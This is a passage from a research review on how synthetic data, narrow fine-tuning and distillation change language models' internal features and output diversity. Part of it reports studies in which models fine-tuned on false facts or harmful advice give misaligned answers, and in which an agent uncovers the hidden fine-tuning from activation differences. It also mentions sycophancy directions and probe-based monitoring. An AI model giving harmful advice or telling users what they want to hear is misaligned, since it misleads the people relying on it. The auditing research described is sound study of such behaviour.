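| GPT-2, 1.0 | 29.3 to 58.6 | 94.9 to 99.8 | 90.2 to 7.2 |
| GPT-2, 0.9 | 29.2 to 44.6 | 87.8 to 25.1 | 94.2 to 22.7 |
| SmolLM2, 1.0 | 13.4 to 14.8 | 90.8 to 91.6 | 91.3 to 83.8 |
| SmolLM2, 0.9 | 13.4 to 23.7 | 83.0 to 24.4 | 91.5 to 21.7 |

At a temperature of 1, the setting used for Pythia and Gemma, neither model's text became more repetitive, and different documents shared fewer phrases by the end. At 0.9, diversity fell by about 70% in both models. A small change in temperature therefore determines whether recursive training produces monotonous text or something closer to noise.

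GPT-2's perplexity doubled at a temperature of 1.0, even though its text became more varied in wording. That increase is about as large as the perplexity gap between Pythia and its control, so damage on this scale doesn't require a loss of lexical diversity. More varied text didn't consistently produce the better model either, since GPT-2 ended up with lower perplexity at 0.9 and SmolLM2 at 1.0.

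The comparison with Pythia isn't exact. Drayson and colleagues fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model in each generation and began every passage with 256 tokens of human text, which would have kept the range of subjects roughly constant. Pythia generated text without a prompt, so its range of subjects could have narrowed even if its wording did not, and measures of repeated phrases would miss that.

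The SAE study therefore shows an effect of training on self-generated text, but it doesn't isolate the effect of low diversity. To find out how much diversity contributes, researchers could measure the range of subjects and wording in each generation's text and train a third chain on human text chosen to be equally narrow. If concepts scattered in that chain too, low diversity would be a likely cause; otherwise, errors in the synthetic text would be a more likely one.

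### Representations of the data and of the model

Several other studies of recursive training report that "representations" degrade, but the word often refers to the model's output. *SIGMA* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2026), for example, tracks collapse through the eigenvalues of embeddings of generated text, and presents needing no access to the model's internals as an advantage. This method can show that the text has become more uniform, but not that the model's internal features have. *Silent Collapse* (Zhang, 2026) does record internal activations on fixed prompts, but it mainly measures how much their average changes between generations, which doesn't show whether the features got worse.

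The distinction is easiest to miss in work on diffusion models, which generate images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. These models also have useful internal representations, which researchers usually take from the middle of the network. In *Stabilizing Self-Consuming Diffusion Models with Latent Space Filtering*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) repeatedly fine-tuned such models on 1,000 images the models had generated, using handwritten digits and celebrity faces. They then examined how clearly the representations of different groups of images separated.

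Their measure, the orthogonal low-rank embedding (OLE) score, compares each group on its own with all the groups together. If $M_c$ is a matrix with one column of activations for each image in group $c$, and $M$ contains all the images, then

$$\text{OLE} = \sum_c \lVert M_c \rVert_* - \lVert M \rVert_*$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_*$ is the sum of the singular values. Take two groups with one image each, and let both activation vectors have length 1. If the vectors are at right angles, the score is 0. At 45 degrees it is 0.15, and if they point the same way it is 0.59. A higher score means that the groups overlap more.

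The score rose with each generation, at every stage of noise removal. Cai and colleagues always measured it with the original model's encoder, which was trained only on real images. The rise therefore shows that the original encoder represented later images less distinctly, but it doesn't establish whether the later models' own features became entangled. Testing that would require passing the same real images through each generation's own encoder.

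The paper also proves that, in a model with two groups and random noise, the minimum expected score rises as the groups' directions move closer together. The theorem assumes that the directions move closer, so it explains why the score rises but not why the images lose their structure.

A fixed encoder makes sense for deciding which images to train on. Cai and colleagues first tried discarding whole batches of images with high OLE scores, but this worked hardly better than choosing at random, because each batch mixed real and synthetic images. They then trained a probe to recognise which digit or type of face a real image showed from the original model's representation of it. In every later generation, they pooled the real images with all the synthetic ones so far and kept the 1,000 that the probe classified most confidently.

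This filter selected more real images than random sampling did, without labels identifying the real ones. On digits and faces, models trained on the images it selected had a lower Fréchet inception distance (FID), a standard measure of how far generated images are from real ones, than models trained using other methods with the same training budget.

The filter improves realism more than diversity. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, filtering produced more realistic images than random sampling did, but they covered less of the variety in real photographs. Selecting for confidence naturally has this effect, because an oddly written 7 is more likely to confuse the probe than a typical one. The filter may therefore discard unusual real images along with bad synthetic ones.

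### From new images to copies

Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, studied a different kind of decline, in which image models start reproducing their training data instead of producing new pictures. They trained the first diffusion model on between 1,024 and 32,768 photographs from CIFAR-10, then trained each later model from scratch on images generated by the one before it. Their generalization score measures novelty as the average distance from each generated image to the nearest training image.

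The score fell almost exponentially over the generations. It fell more slowly with larger datasets, and with only 1,024 images the model copied from the start. The dataset stayed the same size within each chain, so a shortage of images can't explain the fall. Shi and colleagues argue that the images held less and less information, which they measured by estimating entropy. For a fixed number of images, the estimate depends only on how far each one is from its nearest neighbour.

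The training data's entropy fell along with the generalization score, and the correlation between the entropy and the logarithm of the score was 0.91. The total variance of the images fell only slightly and was a much poorer predictor of the score. For example, replacing half of 1,000 varied images with near-duplicates of the other half would barely change the variance, because the images would still spread across almost the same range. The entropy would fall, however, because every image would now have a very close neighbour. A researcher who tracked only variance would miss most of this loss of diversity.

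Part of the correlation follows from the definitions. If the training distribution consists of tight clusters, even a perfect generator that draws new images from that distribution will get a low score without copying anything, because every new image will be close to some training image. Dividing the score by the typical distance between neighbouring training images would help to distinguish copying from clustering. In later generations the outputs do look like copies of their nearest training images, but this is also hard to interpret when the training set is full of near-duplicates.

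The better evidence that diversity matters comes from an intervention. In each generation, Shi and colleagues produced twice as many images as they needed and kept a subset chosen to be far apart. With no real images in the pool, this slowed both the decline in novelty and the rise in FID. They also varied the share of the images they kept:

| Share of generated images kept | FID (lower is better) |
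|---|---|
| 20% | 56.0 |
| 40% | 44.7 |
| 60% | 40.0 |
| 80% | 38.2 |
| 100% | 49.5 |

Training on the most spread-out 80% of images gave better results than training on all of them, so the benefit can't come from more data. The selection might also favour better images, such as those that had not yet drifted towards a cluster, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of diversity. It is still one of the few recursive experiments in which researchers deliberately changed diversity.

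The gains were also large when the pool included real images, but those gains are harder to attribute to diversity. Real images tend to lie far from the synthetic clusters, so the method picks them more often. In one experiment with faces, 65% of the selected images in the eighth generation were real, compared with 12.5% under random selection.

The trade-off between quality and variety is easier to see with guidance, the setting that Sariyildiz and colleagues lowered to get more varied images. When Shi and colleagues used guidance to generate handwritten digits over several generations, the digits were clear, but those within each class soon became nearly identical. At the eighth generation, FID was 66.2 without selection for spread and 22.4 with it.

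Shi and colleagues don't explain why entropy falls. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) traces some of the drift to generators stopping just before they remove all the noise. Each generation therefore blurs the distribution a little, and the finest structure is lost first. But blurring would tend to spread clusters out, so it can't explain the near-duplicates.

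Shi and colleagues calculated distances between images with DINOv2, a separate vision model that stayed fixed throughout. Their results link the diversity of the training data to the novelty of the output, but none of these measurements concerns the internal representations of the models in the chain.

### What memorization looks like inside a network

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space*, studied internal representations, though not in models trained on their own output. They analysed a small network that removes noise from images using one hidden layer. When the layer has at least as many units as there are training images, and the images are far enough apart, training can reach a solution in which each image has its own unit, whose weights are a scaled copy of that image. A noisy version of the image then activates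 that unit strongly and the others hardly at all, a pattern Zhang and colleagues call a spiky representation.

When there are many images and fewer units, the units must encode the main ways in which similar images vary. Each image then moderately activates many units, and the network can combine these units to produce new pictures. Experiments supported the theory. After training on five photographs of faces, the hidden units encoded the faces themselves, while after training on 10,000 they encoded general patterns. In large image generators, including Stable Diffusion, memorised pictures also produced spikier activations than new ones.

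The memorised representations were also less useful. Zhang and colleagues tried to edit images by adding a direction to the activations, for instance to change an image's style. This worked well for new images but poorly for memorised ones, where a unit that stores a single photograph leaves little to adjust.

This theory suggests how a loss of diversity could affect a model's features. In the small network, a group of near-identical images has only one strong direction of variation, so it would act much like a single image and take up a single unit. If a chain of models produced ever tighter clusters, as in the experiments of Shi and colleagues, the later models should develop spikier representations. Nobody has yet tested this by recording activations in such a chain.

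Memorization concentrates information in a few units, as it did in Park and colleagues' transformers, where single neurons stored parts of a small training set. We would therefore expect the opposite of what happened in Pythia, where information spread over more latents. This difference may arise because the diffusion models in the chain trained on the same images at least 500 times in each generation, while Pythia trained on each synthetic passage once and had little opportunity to memorize it. If so, training on a model's own output could make features either more concentrated or more diffuse, depending on how varied the text is and how many times the model trains on it.

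## Fine-tuning on narrow synthetic text

Developers fine-tune existing models on synthetic text about one subject much more often than they train a model only on its own unprompted output, which is rare. Such a single-subject dataset clearly lacks variety. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 narrowly fine-tuned models, built on seven chat models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*.

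Twenty of the 33 models were trained on synthetic documents that present false information as true, such as bad cake-baking tips or a report that Kansas voters accepted an abortion ban. Each training set normally had 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens, or roughly 20 million tokens on one topic. Six other models were trained on harmful medical, financial or sports advice, six on a word-guessing game, and one on lists of numbers that gave it a preference for cats.

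### A trace on unrelated text

Minder and colleagues ran each fine-tuned model and its original on the same 10,000 passages of ordinary text. They recorded the activations at the middle layer for the first five tokens and averaged the difference at each position $j$:

$$\bar\delta_j = \text{average of } \left(h_j^{\text{fine-tuned}} - h_j^{\text{original}}\right)$$

Differences that depend on the passage mostly cancel out in the average. What remains is a constant shift, present whatever the text is about.

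This shift can be read in two ways. The first is to insert it into the model's activations during a prompt that repeats tokens, so that the model's next prediction shows which tokens the shift most resembles. For one model fine-tuned on text about cakes, the top predictions included "Culinary". Across the groups of models, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens related to the fine-tuning topic, measured at whichever position gave the clearest result. The second is to add a scaled-up version of the shift to the activations while the model answers an unrelated request. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the cake model wrote something more like a baking manual.

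To check whether these readings would inform someone who didn't know the answer, Minder and colleagues gave them to an agent based on GPT-5. The agent could also ask the original and fine-tuned models a limited number of questions. Another language model then graded the agent's description of the fine-tuning from 1 to 5, where 2 usually meant that the agent had the broad topic right.

| What the agent had | Models graded 2 or higher | Models graded 4 or higher |
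|---|---|---|
| Readings of the shift, no questions | 82% | 24% |
| Readings of the shift, five questions | 91% | 30% |
| No readings, 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

A grade of 2 is fairly generous, but the agent with no questions still did far better than the one with 50. The readings also helped a weaker agent, which reached 97% with them and 12% without them.

Minder and colleagues could still read the shift when they compared the fine-tuned model with the version from before any chat training. That difference also includes everything the model learned in chat training, yet the agent did about as well on the five false-fact datasets they tried. On these tokens, a small amount of narrow text at the end of training left a clearer shift than all the chat training before it.

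### Easy to read, but harmful elsewhere

A constant shift makes sense as a response to narrow data. When every training document is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by expecting cakes before it has read anything. Minder and colleagues therefore suspected overfitting, and tested this by removing the shift. If $P$ is the projection onto the direction of $\bar\delta$, the edited activation is

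$$\tilde h = P\,h^{\text{original}} + (I - P)\,h^{\text{fine-tuned}}$$

For example, suppose the shift lies along the first of two coordinates. If the original activation is (1, 3) and the fine-tuned one is (5, 2), the edited activation is (1, 2). The researchers then run the later layers on the edited activations and measure how the prediction loss changes.

This edit increased the loss on the fine-tuning documents in all three models. On ordinary text, it lowered the loss in a Qwen model and a Llama model, so the shift had been making their predictions worse. In Gemma-3-1B, it raised the loss on ordinary text slightly, but about as much as replacing activations along unrelated directions did. The fine-tuned Gemma model's activations had moved so far from the original's that almost any such replacement raised the loss.

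Narrow training therefore produced a change that is easy to read and makes the model less general, much like the change in the hypothetical model trained on a single contract template.

The result is limited evidence of degradation in either sense. Minder and colleagues intervened on the model's internals, but they measured the effect by the loss on ordinary text, which is an output measure. They did not run probes or transfer tests on unrelated concepts, so the model's older features may have survived intact. *Facts in Stats*, by contrast, found that narrow training at the end damaged features that had worked well. Minder and colleagues also detected the fine-tuning topic from the *change* in the model, which usually required comparing it with the original. An exception was a version of Gemma-3-1B in which they had fine-tuned all the weights, where the fine-tuned model's activations were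 enough to reveal the topic. Most of the other models had used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights.

The study also lacks a matched set of human-written documents on the same topics. Forty thousand articles by human bakers might leave much the same trace, so the effect is probably due to narrow data in general rather than synthetic data in particular.

### Mixing in ordinary text

If narrowness causes the shift, broader data should reduce it. Minder and colleagues added between 4,000 and 80,000 passages of ordinary web text to the 40,000 synthetic documents. Even the smallest addition substantially weakened the trace. With equal amounts of web and synthetic text, the agent's average grade was too low to count as identifying the topic. With twice as much web text as synthetic text, steering with the shift had almost no effect on what the models wrote about.

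A simple calculation suggests why a little ordinary text goes such a long way. Before a model has read anything, its best guess about the topic is the topic's share of the training data. In terms of log-odds, that guess is:

| Web passages per cake document | Share of texts about cakes | Log-odds of cakes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | No upper limit |
| 0.1 | 91% | 2.3 |
| 1 | 50% | 0 |
| 2 | 33% | −0.7 |
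| Ordinary web text, if 1 text in 10,000 is about cakes | 0.01% | −9.2 |

With purely narrow data, the model can keep lowering its loss by predicting cakes with more certainty. Adding a few ordinary passages limits this, because a model that was completely certain of cakes would have a very high loss on them. The model can also lower its loss on the mixed data by learning to tell the two kinds of text apart. Mixing weakens the trace but does not erase it. By this calculation, some trace should remain at a ratio of 1 to 2, since a third of the texts are about cakes, and in one of the three models a few related tokens did remain. *Diff Mining* (2026), which compares the two models' token predictions instead of their activations, found more topic-related tokens than the activation method at every ratio up to 1 to 2.

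Mixing in web text also made the models learn the false facts less well. The trade-off was sharpest in the Llama model, where a tenth as much web text removed nearly all of the trace but also weakened the intended belief. Training on fewer synthetic documents had similar effects. The experiment therefore can't fully distinguish whether the trace shrank because the representation became less narrow or because the model learned less.

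Some other results suggest that a weaker trace doesn't always mean fine-tuning changed the model less. When Minder and colleagues added ordinary chat data to the harmful-advice datasets, the trace became weaker, but the models still gave misaligned answers. The type of advice affected misalignment much more than mixing did. The mixed false-fact models trained for up to three times as many steps as the unmixed ones, which should have moved them further from the original model, but removing the shift hurt them only about half as much on the fine-tuning documents.

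Blocking the shift directly worked less well than changing the data. The researchers deleted the relevant directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning so that the model couldn't use them. Substantial traces still appeared, and the topic became harder for the agent to identify in only one of three models.

Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2026), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, found a related benefit at an earlier stage of training, though they measured only prediction loss. They trained small models on web text, then introduced code or maths before fine-tuning. Models that kept some web text ended up with lower loss on both the target task and general web text than models that switched entirely to the specialised data. But the mixed run introduced code after 12.6 billion tokens and the code-only run after 83 billion, so timing may explain some of the difference.

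### Broader fine-tuning leaves little trace

Ordinary chat training covers thousands of subjects, and Minder and colleagues found little or no readable trace of it when they compared three chat models with their base versions. The one apparent exception was seven Chinese phrases, such as "on this basis", at a single token position in Qwen3-1.7B. They didn't have these models' training data and used a different public chat dataset for comparison, so they might have missed a subtler trace.

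They also tested three versions of a vision-language model that other researchers had adapted to biomedical, food or satellite images. These datasets were less repetitive than the false-fact documents and left only faint traces. Even so, an agent given only the readings did better than one allowed 50 questions. Across the models, training on one false story left a strong trace, training on one field left a weak one, and training on general chat left almost none. This is the order one would expect if narrowness matters, but the models differ in too many ways for a controlled comparison.

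This damage may therefore not occur in models fine-tuned on a broad range of synthetic answers. For the same reason, results from narrowly fine-tuned models, which safety researchers often use as test cases, may make the effects of fine-tuning look easier to detect than they usually are.

### Where output diversity falls

Broad post-training leaves little trace of this kind, but it does make a model's answers more alike. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured this in Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model whose developers released a copy after each stage of post-training. The stages are supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers, direct preference optimization (DPO) on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning (RL) with rewards for good answers.

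Two versions of the model went through these stages with different data. The Think version was trained on about 2.3 million synthetic reasoning traces written by two teacher models. The Instruct version started from the Think model after SFT and was trained on about 2.2 million more examples from a wider range of sources. For each prompt, the researchers generated 16 answers and measured the mean distance between their embeddings. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over 15 tasks.

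| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | −62 | −38 |
| DPO | −4 | −23 |
| RL | +4 | −5 |
| Diversity remaining | 38% | 34% |

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the Think model's steep early drop in diversity to its two similar teachers. The Instruct model recovered a median of 40% of the diversity lost in the Think SFT stage, which fits that explanation. But its data also differed in format and content, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of sources. Schaffelder and Gatt compared one source of answers with four and found little difference in the diversity of the resulting model's output. In Olmo 3, the extra diversity at the SFT stage didn't last, since both versions ended up with about a third of the original diversity.

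Most of the lost diversity is in meaning. On creative writing prompts, the Think model's word-level diversity score rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its semantic score fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Its stories became more similar even though their wording became more varied. Anyone who checked such a model's output for repeated phrases before using it as training data would wrongly conclude that the stories were diverse.

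Some of the lost diversity had no value, because it came from the base model's many different wrong answers, which training removes. Among correct answers alone, less than 10% of the fall in diversity remained on a set of Python programming problems, but 83% remained on a test of following formatting instructions.

Models trained with RL without SFT or DPO first kept 93% of the base model's diversity. But they were much less accurate, scoring between 50% and 61% on grade-school maths problems, compared with 93% for the final Think model.

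Karouzos and colleagues warn that varied outputs are not the same as "representational diversity", their term for outputs that reflect different perspectives. A model could answer a political question in 16 different ways and take the same side every time. The term does not refer to a model's internal representations, which the study did not examine.

### Information that survives a worse output

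*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), a probing study of closely related models, suggests that a model's output and internal representations can change separately. It tested how well models recall information from earlier in a prompt, and trained probes to read the same information from their activations. In OLMo-2-7B, broad SFT reduced recall failures from 194 to 58 out of 400 and made the information easier to read from the activations, at least for this task, with probe accuracy rising from 79% to 95%. DPO and RL changed both measures very little.

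In one run of RL on programming problems, starting from an Olmo 3 base model, recall fell from 59% to 51% over 2,400 steps, while the accuracy of a probe refitted during training showed no trend. According to the study, this doesn't prove that the information stayed constant, but anyone who looked only at the answers would have assumed that the model was losing it.

### Effective rank through post-training

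*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) measured effective rank through the same three stages in Tülu 3.1, an open 8-billion-parameter model. The rank of the model's final-layer activations rose steadily during SFT and DPO, then fell during RL.

Rank rose in the two stages where Olmo 3's outputs became much less varied. The two results come from different models, but both could hold in one model without contradiction. Effective rank depends on how differently a model represents different texts, while Karouzos and colleagues measured how much its answers to a single prompt vary. A model could represent 1,000 questions differently and still give 16 identical answers to each one.

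Representations with higher rank were not clearly better. Li and colleagues fine-tuned successive pretraining checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model on a set of dialogues. Checkpoints with more pretraining had higher rank and did better on held-out dialogues from that set, but worse on dialogues from another set. The researchers suggest that the extra dimensions help a model memorise particular instructions.

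The fall in rank during RL also came with gains and losses in performance. After 2,400 steps, the model was more likely than before to solve a competition maths problem at least once in 16 attempts, but less likely to do so in 256. It had become more reliable on problems it could solve, but apparently no longer used some of the less likely approaches.

Li and colleagues describe their findings as mainly correlational. They also calculate rank from covariance eigenvalues, and a few dominant directions can distort this measure of rank more than other versions. Their own tests show that those directions may matter little. Pythia-1B answered 84% of a set of science questions correctly, and 85% after they deleted the ten directions with the most variance. When they kept only those ten, accuracy fell to 23%, so most of what the model needed for the task was in directions that contribute little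 to the variance.

A weight matrix can be written as a sum, $W = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$, in which each term maps an input direction $v_i$ to an output direction $u_i$ with strength $\sigma_i$. Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026), in *GRRR*, split the changes from post-training into changes in strength and changes in which input directions map to which output directions. They then removed the changes in strength and tested the models on maths problems. In 24 of the 25 cases where post-training had helped, the score stayed within 4.3 points of the full post-trained model's.

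The exception was a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to imitate the far larger DeepSeek-R1, which lost 20.3 points. This was the most aggressive imitation in the study. Post-training seems mostly to reconnect directions the model already uses or connect new ones. These results concern weights, so they don't show how easily a researcher could isolate any particular feature.

### The same problems, two training methods

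Narrow subject matter can cause different amounts of damage. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (Shi, Han et al., 2026) compares two copies of the same base model trained on an identical dataset, one with SFT and the other with RL. In SFT the model imitates a teacher's complete solutions, while in RL it writes its own and is typically rewarded for correct answers. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B.

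| Test | Base model | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | 40.0% | 69.2% | 71.4% |
| Science questions | 86.9% | 79.4% | 90.7% |
| Common-sense questions | 77.6% | 30.1% | 76.1% |

The two copies improved by similar amounts at maths, but only the SFT copy got much worse at other tasks. Both were trained on the same dataset, so its narrow range of problems can't explain the difference. The source of the solutions may explain it, because a teacher's solutions can be very different from what the model would write. The common-sense score may also exaggerate the loss, if the SFT model had learned to write long solutions and no longer answered simple questions in the expected way.

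To compare the models' features, the researchers used a crosscoder, a variant of the SAE that learns a single dictionary for two or more models. Each latent has a separate direction for each model. If $d^{\text{base}}$ and $d^{\text{tuned}}$ are those directions, then

$$\text{specificity} = \frac{\lVert d^{\text{tuned}} \rVert_1}{\lVert d^{\text{base}} \rVert_1 + \lVert d^{\text{tuned}} \rVert_1}$$

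where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ is the sum of absolute values. A latent that matters equally to both models scores 0.5, and one that exists only in the fine-tuned model scores 1. Most latents scored close to 0.5 after either kind of training. SFT quickly added many highly specialised features, which then changed little, while RL made smaller changes that continued throughout training.

Model-specific latents should be interpreted with some caution, because some of the apparent difference between two models can come from how the dictionary was trained. In their survey of superposition, Shi and colleagues, a different group, describe a test on artificial data in which the true features were known. The test showed an apparent difference between shared and model-specific latents with a dictionary of 1,024 latents for 700 features, but not with 4,096 latents for 450 features.

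*Rewriting or Reweighting?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides similar evidence from a different method. It identifies activation directions associated with two unwanted behaviours, endless repetition and telling users what they want to hear. SFT substantially moved these directions. RL changed the behaviour but mostly left the directions in place, altering how often the model entered the associated states or how strongly they affected its output. A developer who monitors a model with a fixed probe would therefore have more reason to refit the probe after SFT than after RL.

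### Varying only the wording

None of these post-training studies changes the diversity of the data while keeping its amount and subject fixed. Iyer and Shani (2026), in *Every Part Has Its Role*, come closer. They trained Llama-3-8B further on scientific abstracts, news and YouTube comments, adding copies of sentences with a noun, verb or adjective replaced by a synonym or a broader term. For example, "The tired coach ran home" might become "The tired trainer ran home". For each of these models, they trained a control on the same number of sentences, with the original wording repeated.

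More varied wording didn't consistently help. It improved perplexity by an average of 5.5% for models trained on news, but made it 8.2% worse for those trained on abstracts. Varying the verbs gave the most reliable gains on seven classification tasks. Iyer and Shani compared the models' internal representations using CKA and linear probes, and found that the wording changes that helped most on these tasks were not necessarily the ones that changed the representations most.

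Some of the substitutions were poor, which makes the effect of variety hard to separate from the effect of errors. For example, a dictionary that ignores context can replace "coach" with "bus" in a sentence about a person, which makes the training text more varied but also introduces a mistake.

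## What distillation does to the student's internals

Distillation can use human text or text written by the teacher. When a student learns to match a teacher's probabilities on human text, that text is as varied as it would be without a teacher, so if the student's features are worse, less diverse text can't be the cause. Teacher-written text may well be less varied.

In on-policy distillation, the student generates the text and the teacher supplies the probabilities, so the diversity of the text depends on the student.

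Probability matching on human text usually combines two losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$ is the ordinary next-token loss, $q$ and $p$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities, and the KL divergence measures how much they differ. If a passage continues "I work at the" with "hospital", ordinary training rewards only that word. The teacher might also give some probability to "gym" and "restaurant", so the student learns more about the context from the same text.

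### Circuits in a smaller student

*Distilled Circuits* (Haskins and Adams, 2025) compared GPT2, an older 12-layer model, with DistilGPT2, its six-layer student. DistilGPT2 learned mainly by matching GPT2's probabilities on OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. Haskins and Adams looked for the circuit each model uses to continue a sequence of numbers. A circuit is a set of attention heads, MLPs and connections between them that together carry out a task.

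The prompts look like "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2." and stop where the next number belongs. The score is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the correct number's probability and that of the last number in the prompt. GPT2 scores 6.12, which means the correct number is about 455 times as likely as the last one. DistilGPT2 scores 3.75, or about 43 times as likely.

To find the circuit, Haskins and Adams replaced the output of one head or MLP at a time with an average from corrupted prompts. They kept the components whose replacement cut the score by at least 20%, then tested the connections between them in a similar way. Each model's score fell by less than 20% when only the circuit was working. When they switched off the circuit and left the rest of the model working, both scores were slightly negative, so the models were more likely to repeat the last number than to give the correct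 answer.

The table shows how the score changes without the main head for each job:

| Job of the attention head | GPT2 | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Detect repeated items | −28% | No such head |
| Detect the numbers | −33% | −88% |
| Move the numbers to the end of the prompt | −42% | −73% |
| Work out the next number | −35% | −78% |

DistilGPT2 kept three of the four heads but depends more on each of them. Percentages make the difference look slightly larger than it is, because DistilGPT2 starts from a lower score. Without the head that moves the numbers, GPT2's score falls by 2.5 points and DistilGPT2's by 2.7.

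The student's circuit is in some ways easier to interpret. It has fewer parts, and one of its MLPs seems to combine the work of two in GPT2. The head that works out the next number is also more specialised. When Haskins and Adams converted its output into token scores, the top five tokens included the right number for 97% of prompts and the last number given for only 4%. For GPT2's head, the figures were 87% and 59%. The self-trained Pythia changed in the opposite direction, with concepts spreading over more SAE latents.

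However, DistilGPT2 generalizes less well than its teacher, GPT2. When the sequences used number words instead of digits, GPT2 scored 3.8 and DistilGPT2 scored −1.6. DistilGPT2 also failed a task in which Mary and John go to the store, John gives someone a bottle of milk, and the model has to predict "Mary".

Haskins and Adams repeated part of the analysis on two other pairs. DistilBERT is a student of BERT, and Minitron-4B is a version of Llama-3.1-8B from which NVIDIA removed half the layers before training it to match the original's probabilities. The table gives the average drop in the number-sequence score from switching off one component:

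| Teacher and student | Drop in teacher | Drop in student |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2 and DistilGPT2 | 3.1% | 12.2% |
| BERT and DistilBERT | 6.3% | 16.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B and Minitron-4B | 0.8% | 2.2% |

All three students have half as many layers as their teachers. If every component contributed equally, halving their number would double the average drop. The actual ratios are about 4.0, 2.7 and 2.6, so size could explain much of the extra reliance. Haskins and Adams also attribute the students' fragility to having fewer parameters. These results give no reason to blame the training data, since DistilGPT2 and DistilBERT were trained on ordinary human text. Training a six-layer model on the same text without a teacher would separate the effect of imitation from that of size.

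The paper also proposes an alignment score, which compares matched components by their activations and their importance for a task. For GPT2 and DistilGPT2, the score was 0.945 on digits and 0.940 on number words, even though DistilGPT2 can continue only the digit sequences. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the student has kept a working mechanism.

### Imitation without a smaller student

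Using a teacher the same size as the student avoids the problem of shrinking the model. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) trained a student with 1.7 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens of educational web text. The teacher had the same architecture and was trained on the same number of tokens, but with a different random seed. Compared with training without a teacher, perplexity improved by 1.0% on text similar to the training data and by an average of 3.5% on 11 other kinds of text, including legal and biomedical documents. Average accuracy on 15 benchmarks improved by 1.5%.

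This fits the theory of self-distillation, in which early rounds can remove more noise than signal. Part of the gain may also come from human text that only the teacher was trained on, since the two models were trained on different samples from the same collection. Lu and Liu chose the best of six values of $\alpha$ separately for each type of test, which favours distillation slightly. They measured only outputs, but their results don't suggest that imitation by itself makes a model less general.

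Distillation may weaken induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of a pattern and copy what came next. In *Distilled Pretraining*, Goyal, Lopez-Paz and Ahuja (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter teacher on a trillion tokens, then trained 1-billion-parameter students on the same tokens with and without the teacher's probabilities. The distilled student generally did better on standard benchmarks, but worse at finding a fact buried in a long text and at answering from a passage that contradicts common knowledge. Both tasks require copying from the prompt, which models do largely through induction heads.

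Goyal and colleagues attribute this to differences in how predictable the next token is. When many continuations are plausible, the teacher's probabilities are very informative. In a simplified model where each token depends only on the previous one, a student with a perfect teacher needs to see each context once. Without a teacher, it needs to see each context about $p/\epsilon^2$ times, where $p$ is the number of possible next tokens and $\epsilon$ is the acceptable error. With ten possible tokens and an error of 0.1, that is on the order of 1,000 times. But when the right answer is to copy one specific token, the human text already shows which one, and an imperfect teacher adds noise by giving some probability to wrong tokens.

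They tested this on small models trained on sequences in which a trigger token is always followed by the same token, which changes from one sequence to the next. Distillation from an imperfect teacher slowed the learning of this pattern. For the 1-billion-parameter students, they inferred weaker induction heads from the scores, without examining the heads directly. Turning off the teacher's signal for the 15% of tokens that were most predictable to the teacher recovered part of the lost performance on both copying tasks, which supports the explanation.

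Distillation also made the students' answers more varied. With Llama-3.1-8B as the teacher, a distilled student solved 27% of grade-school maths problems at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 23% for a student trained without distillation, though the two did about equally well with one attempt. But Olmo 3's answers became much more alike after training on teacher-written reasoning. Distillation can therefore raise or lower output diversity, depending partly on whether the student receives the teacher's full probabilities or only a sample of its text.

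Good answers don't guarantee that the student has copied the teacher's method. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace tested this in *Circuit Distillation* (2025), using a task that asks which object is in which box. The prompts came from a fixed dataset and the teacher supplied only the answers, so the diversity of the data was the same in every condition. They compared training on answers alone with training that also used CKA to make the student's attention heads resemble matched heads in the teacher's circuit. The table gives the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Llama student, both with all its heads active and with only the heads in its circuit active.

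| Training | All heads | Circuit heads only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 70% |
| Answers only, whole model | 78% | 71% |
| Answers only, circuit heads | 77% | 75% |
| Answers and matched heads | 82% | 79% |
| Answers and randomly paired heads | 63% | 61% |

Ordinary distillation raised accuracy by six points but improved the circuit by only one, so most of the gain depended on heads outside the circuit. Matching the student's heads to the teacher's improved both, while pairing them at random did harm. Wadhwa and colleagues matched heads by how much accuracy fell without them, which doesn't ensure that matched heads have the same function. Aligning whole layers instead of individual heads did almost as well, at 79% and 78%.

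### Text written by the teacher

DeepSeek made its distilled reasoning models by fine-tuning existing models on solutions written by its much larger model R1. The students stay the same size, so this process doesn't require removing any components. In *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, Baek and Tegmark (2025) compared Qwen models of 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters with their R1-distilled versions. For each pair, they trained a crosscoder with 32,768 latents on the middle-layer activations.

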